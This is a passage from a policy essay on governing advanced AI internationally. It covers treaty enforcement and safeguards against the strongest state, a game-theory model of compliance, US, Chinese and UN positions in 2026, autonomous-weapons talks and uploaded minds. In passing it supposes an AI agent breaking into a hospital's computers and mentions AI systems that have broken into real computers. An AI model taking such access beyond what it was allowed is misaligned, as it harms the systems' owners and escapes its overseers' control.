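Using force can also make verification harder, as it did in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) reports that inspectors have since been unable to verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that the head of the IAEA was still asking for access in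 October 2026. Similarly, air strikes on a data centre might destroy the chips but leave other governments with no idea who had copies of the model.

### Who would restrain the enforcer?

The economist Bryan Caplan feared that a world government could become permanently totalitarian. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that totalitarian regimes have tended to weaken when new leaders lost faith in the system, and when people could see that life was better elsewhere. Under a world government, people would have no other country to compare with their own. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. He guessed 0.1% if the number of countries didn't fall, and 25% if it fell to one.

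To stop every violator, a body that enforced an AI treaty would have to see inside every large data centre and be able to defeat any army that protected one. It might also need the most capable AI in the world. It wouldn't run schools or collect taxes, but even a body that could only forbid things could create a sole controller by enforcing the rules selectively. If there were ten advanced AI projects and it shut down nine, it would hand control to the owner of the tenth.

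Scher and colleagues defend their treaty on the grounds that the present path is riskier. This is reasonable if superintelligence is close and no safer treaty is available. But even then, the drafters would have a strong reason to add safeguards, which should be judged by whether they would restrain the strongest member.

Dividing the keys to a shutdown system among several countries helps against a corrupt official or a small group of governments. Suppose nine other countries each hold a key, and the strongest member has an independent 20% chance of bringing each of them under its influence. If a shutdown takes six keys, the strongest member has only a 0.3% chance of controlling enough to shut down whatever it likes. But it has about a 9% chance of controlling four, which is enough to block a shutdown of its own projects. If a shutdown takes five keys, both chances are about 2%. And if the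 data centres are on its territory, it can send soldiers to remove the switches, though the others would at least know that something was wrong.

Rotating membership stops the same officials from running the body for decades, and choosing members by lot would make it harder to bribe them in advance. But the strongest country keeps its army and its chips when it loses its seat, and it may refuse to join on those terms. On the UN Security Council, ten members serve two-year terms, while the other five hold permanent seats and a veto, which were their conditions for taking part.

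Courts can limit how an enforcer treats weaker people. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down EU rules that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN sanctions list, because he had no proper chance to answer the evidence against him. A company whose chips the council had seized should have a proper chance to answer the evidence against it. Courts have much less power over a strong state. When the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting rebels in Nicaragua, the United States ignored the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

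A limited mandate would let the enforcement body stop certain training runs but not govern anyone, build its own superintelligence or keep emergency powers without renewal. Strong states can stretch such limits. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and the NATO air campaign that followed helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China complained that the campaign exceeded the mandate, but their complaints did not prevent his overthrow.

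None of these safeguards would stop the strongest member if it were far ahead and willing to break the rules. They would still make a takeover more visible and give that member's own judges, soldiers and engineers clearer grounds to refuse to help. Other countries could restrain the strongest member only if they kept something it needed, such as the factories that make its chips, or enough computing power to resist it. An AI agreement could cap each member's share of the world's AI chips, much as Intelsat capped votes. A cap on chips would be harder to ignore than a voting rule, but the strongest member would have to agree to it while it still had the power to refuse.

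## Whether governments and companies would join

Governments can refuse to sign even a well-designed AI treaty. In September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the dangers of increasingly capable AI. At the meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

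The United States is ahead in AI and may think it has more to lose from limits than anyone else. A standard game theory model shows when such a country would still do better to cooperate.

### When it pays to keep an agreement

Suppose two governments have agreed to limit AI, and each chooses in every round whether to keep the agreement or break it. Each gets a payoff of R if both keep it and a lower payoff, P, if both break it. If only one breaks it, that government gets the highest payoff, T, and the other gets the lowest.

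If two governments play only once, each does better by breaking the agreement. If they play repeatedly, each can comply until the other cheats and then never comply again. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one, so that *d* = 0.9 means a benefit next round is worth 90% as much as the same benefit now.

1. Keeping the agreement forever is worth R + *d*R + *d*²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − *d*).
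2. Breaking it is worth T now and P in every later round, or T + *d*P/(1 − *d*).
3. Keeping it is at least as good if R/(1 − *d*) ≥ T + *d*P/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, *d* has to be at least 2/4, or 0.5. If better AI makes cheating more valuable and raises T to 21, *d* has to be at least 18/20, or 0.9. An agreement that used to hold may then fail, even though the governments are as patient as before.

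Political instability lowers *d* further. A president might weigh the next round at 0.95 but see a 20% chance that a successor will abandon the agreement anyway. The effective weight is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is enough when T is 5 but not when it is 21. The United States has joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice, so its rivals have reason to worry that a later president would abandon this one.

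Inspections help by shortening each round, which lasts as long as it takes the other side to notice a breach and respond. If a government discounts the future by 5% a year and a response takes two years, *d* is 0.95², or just over 0.9. If a response takes five years, *d* is only 0.77.

All this assumes that the other side *can* respond. If cheating produces a decisive lead, the repeated game ends and the winner keeps its gains. Patience may then make cheating more attractive. Take a government that cares about the distant future as much as the present, so that only its long-run average payoff matters. Complying gives it 3 per round. If cheating has a probability *p* of bringing permanent dominance, worth 21 per round, and otherwise leads to 1 per round, the expected average is 1 + 20*p*. Cheating is better if *p* is above 10%.

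Fear of losing control of the AI has the opposite effect, because T is an average over all the outcomes a cheat might face. If cheating brings a 10% chance of a catastrophe that the government values at −139, T falls from 21 to 0.9 × 21 − 0.1 × 139 = 5, and the threshold for *d* returns to 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why leaders' beliefs about the danger can matter as much as who is ahead.

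### The United States, China and the countries in between

American officials object to international control of AI in almost any form. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said her country would not hand power over AI to international organisations that authoritarian governments might influence (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In November President Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (VOA).

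Lovelace's objection is reasonable, even if it may also serve as an excuse for staying ahead. Many UN members are dictatorships, and some would welcome AI rules that made surveillance easier. An American who trusts her own courts more than a majority vote of UN members has a sensible reason to keep those governments out of the decision. But the objection is about who should run an international body, and it doesn't rule out equal limits on the United States and China, with inspectors from both. The United States accepted limits of that kind on its nuclear weapons for decades.

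China takes the opposite position in public. At the Security Council meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian article on the UN's AI debates, he said the opposing view would help some major powers preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. China also sponsored a 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI cooperation that 140 countries supported, and has promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in 2025.

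A country that is behind in AI has good reason to favor rules that slow the leader and spread access to the technology. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) argues that Beijing is content to sound principled about governance while giving up none of its capability. China's offer would be more convincing if it included a cap on Chinese training runs and a date for the first foreign inspection.

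Many smaller powers want international rules but have no frontier AI companies to restrain. On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

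The Call for Control creates no legal duties, and a government can spend years exploring an institution without creating it. It is still the clearest sign that a sizeable group of governments would join an institution with inspectors. Some of them also have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chip-making machines, so a treaty group that included the Dutch could put pressure on countries that stayed out, provided the Dutch government was willing to use that power against the United States, its main military ally.

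American policy could change too. In November, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She is one of 435 representatives, and her party doesn't hold the presidency. But judging by the model, a frightening accident could win over people who now consider only the potential gains.

### Companies, scientists and campaigners

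Several heads of AI companies say they would like to slow down. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to "pace the frontier" until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help with the details. The Brussels Times reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed.

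These positions partly follow the companies' interests. A company near the front loses little from a pause that holds everyone in place, while Nvidia sells chips that buyers would need less urgently in a slowdown. But interests don't explain everything. Two months after Meta's chief executive signed the White House Accord, the company's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay saying it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. He wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path".

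A chief executive can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. If five companies agreed to a pause, and each had an independent 90% chance of keeping to it for a year, the chance that all five would do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Each company would know this and have a reason to prepare for the pause to fail, which would make failure more likely. Within one country, a law that applied to all five would remove most of this problem, but governments would face the same problem with each other.

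Access to markets could give companies a reason to join before any treaty exists. France's President Macron said in November that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed a statement called the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The European Union could impose such a rule without American consent, though the United States might respond with tariffs. A company that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe would probably accept an outside audit to keep selling there, but it might leave if it had to give up its best model.

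Scientists and campaigners can't sign a treaty, and they don't all want the same one. The Future of Life Institute is campaigning to prohibit superintelligence. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants the UN to focus on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. Governments could agree on her proposal much sooner, but it wouldn't restrict what companies build.

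These groups have some access. More than 1,000 organisations took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, alongside delegations from 163 countries. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies have asked governments to act together but haven't participated meaningfully in UN discussions of AI. He said the UN's next chance to strengthen the Dialogue and its scientific panel comes in 2027 or 2028.

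### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments were most willing to make promises that required little of them. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of the 2025 AI summit in Paris. In February 2026 the United States joined the next summit's Delhi Declaration, whose commitments are voluntary. A voluntary text can establish shared language for a later treaty, but joining one is poor evidence that a government would accept inspectors.

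The September agreement between the United States and China was narrower but more practical. The two countries set up a regular dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and left without doing damage, Washington might see an embarrassing software fault and Beijing an attack. The Tribune notes that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

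Ahead of the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Sharing test methods doesn't threaten that lead much, since a good safety test helps a developer without revealing how to build a better model. It could also get engineers from both countries used to working together before anyone asks them to inspect each other's data centres.

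After the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. At the same summit, however, the two leaders signed a joint declaration on strategic stability with Russia's President Putin, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa* (2026), a Romanian news report.

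Without a text of the agreement, it is uncertain what Trump and Xi agreed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same interview. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions". In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a minor operation. Neither version addresses sole control, since a president who commanded an army of obedient robots by himself would count as the human involved.

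Competition also continued alongside the agreement. Four days before Bessent's interview, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries.

The near-unanimity of 2025 at the UN broke down. In November 2026, Russia introduced a draft resolution co-sponsored by North Korea, Belarus, Burkina Faso and Nicaragua. According to CNews, the draft stresses the importance of preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. This comes closer to rejecting sole control than anything in the US–China agreements, though the draft excludes military uses and wouldn't be legally binding.

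A UN General Assembly committee of all member states approved Russia's draft resolution on artificial intelligence by 79 votes to 57. There were 47 abstentions according to a UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), but 42 according to Russian accounts. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to the Russian news agency TASS, cited in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

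The 57 governments that voted against the draft had reasons other than support for monopoly. The European Union said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun, Canada called its objections mainly procedural, and the United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Western governments may also have disliked supporting anything that Russia and North Korea proposed. The vote therefore shows that UN members disagree about who should lead on AI, but it is much weaker evidence of how many would accept a binding rule against monopoly.

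| Date | What the General Assembly or its committee decided on | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | Consensus | – | – |
| December 2025 | Demanding human control of nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| December 2025 | Holding talks on military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| February 2026 | Approving the panel's members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
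| November 2026 | Russia's draft on AI governance | 79 | 57 | 47 |

The first decision comes from the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* and the next two from its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States opposed all four texts that went to a vote. Russia voted against both military texts in 2025, so its concern about concentrated power over AI doesn't extend to its own armed forces. France and Britain voted against the text on nuclear command.

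The full General Assembly is due to consider the Russian draft in December 2026. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Trump and Xi may hold their fourth meeting of the year there. The summit is unlikely to produce a treaty on AI. The United States, the host, has narrowed the G20's agenda, and NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) lists AI under innovation.

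### Fourteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Rules for autonomous weapons should be easier to agree on than rules for superintelligence, because the weapons already exist and people can see what they do. Countries have been discussing these weapons at the UN in Geneva for 14 years. UN Secretary-General Guterres wanted them to start negotiating a binding agreement in 2026. In November they instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding, according to the Associated Press article *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

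About 100 countries want new binding rules on autonomous weapons. Dias (2026) reports in *ONU prepara regras para controlar desenvolvimento de 'robôs assassinos' até 2028* that the United States, Russia and Israel say existing humanitarian law is enough. They have a reasonable point, since the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever weapon an army uses. But those laws don't require a human to approve an attack, and a robot army that obeyed them could still carry out a coup.

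The talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block any proposal. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance of at least one objection would be about 72% (1 − 0.99¹²⁸). An AI treaty that required consensus would have the same problem.

Supporters could leave the forum and write a treaty without the countries that object. Opponents of nuclear weapons did this, and their ban has been in force since 2021. At its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, its 75 parties called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The treaty may strengthen the moral case against nuclear weapons, but it doesn't restrain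 the countries that have them. A ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would probably have similar effects.

### How fast governments can make a treaty

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it doubles about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much it would grow in the time governments took to make three earlier treaties.

| Treaty | From | To entry into force | Time | Growth in effective compute |
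|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Final talks, July 1963 | October 1963 | 3 months | Less than 2-fold |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | First American draft, August 1965 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months | About 38,000-fold |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Opening of the conference, December 1973 | November 1994 | 21 years | Too large to be a useful forecast |

Effective compute measures what goes into AI, so a 38,000-fold increase doesn't mean AI would be 38,000 times as capable or dangerous. The growth may slow as chips and electricity run short. But even a tenth of that increase would make a training limit chosen at the start of negotiations useless by the end.

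The Test Ban is the encouraging case. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the text in under two weeks, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. But they had already spent years on earlier talks, and they succeeded partly by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere.

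An AI treaty could follow the same method by starting with very large data centres, which satellites can see. Governments could prepare the rest of the text, the inspection equipment and the staff now, so they wouldn't have to begin from nothing after an accident. At the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants the framework to include credible, independent oversight. The organisers weren't seeking a treaty, but work on shared tests and incident reports would shorten later negotiations.

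Governments could also reduce the risk of joining first by agreeing that a treaty takes effect only once particular countries have ratified it. The United States could then sign without risking being bound while China was not. But too long a list can keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and still isn't in force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty named only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and required any 40 others. An AI treaty might name just the United States and China.

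### Who a two-power deal leaves out

A deal between the United States and China would be quicker than a global treaty and would cover most of the leading developers, but it would leave out 191 UN members and nearly four-fifths of the world's people. The Tribune warns that the two countries' dialogue could grow from preventing accidents into setting rules for everyone else. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had not signed the Call for Control at its launch, has stayed out of WAICO and has no part in the US–China channel. Other countries could therefore define an "AI incident" before India has a say.

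In Barbados, Guterres called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He said that power used to move between countries but was now moving from states to a small number of companies and people. A two-power deal might slow that shift by strengthening two states, but it would do little for a village girl in Azerbaijan, because neither government answers to her and the companies she might complain about are also abroad.

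She could still gain from the deal, because preventing a war or a superintelligence that nobody could control would protect her as much as anyone in Beijing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example of how others can join a deal later. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote its main drafts, but they needed other countries to sign, and those countries obtained promises of peaceful nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament. The disarmament promise turned out to be weak, so smaller states should ask for things they will receive at the start, such as inspectors from several regions, a vote on lifting any ban, and guaranteed computing power.

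The last of these matters because a formal seat is of little use to a government that can't test an AI system. Rich countries have about 500 teams that respond to AI incidents and poor countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because poor countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue. Participants in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. These would help with testing but would be far too small to balance American or Chinese power.

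### Nobody is negotiating for uploaded minds

The Call for Control does not mention uploaded minds or people not yet born, and neither do the published accounts of the US–China dialogue, the Shenzhen understanding, the Russian draft or the Barbados summit. This is understandable, since nobody can upload a person and governments are dealing with AI systems that have already broken into real computers.

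The language they are choosing could still cause problems later if it is applied to uploaded minds. The Call for Control says AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". If a court counted Ana, the uploaded woman, as AI, the principle would support her host's power over her. If it counted her as human, a government could run a thousand copies of one loyal officer, put them in command of its weapons and claim that humans were involved in every decision. So a treaty would need to protect uploads as persons without letting their copies replace independent human judgment.

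Negotiators would probably have to give up very little to add a rule on uploaded minds now. No company earns money from uploaded workers and no army depends on them, so in the model the gain from breaking such a rule is close to zero. Getting it onto the agenda would be harder, because uploaded people can't lobby and no government has yet taken up their case.
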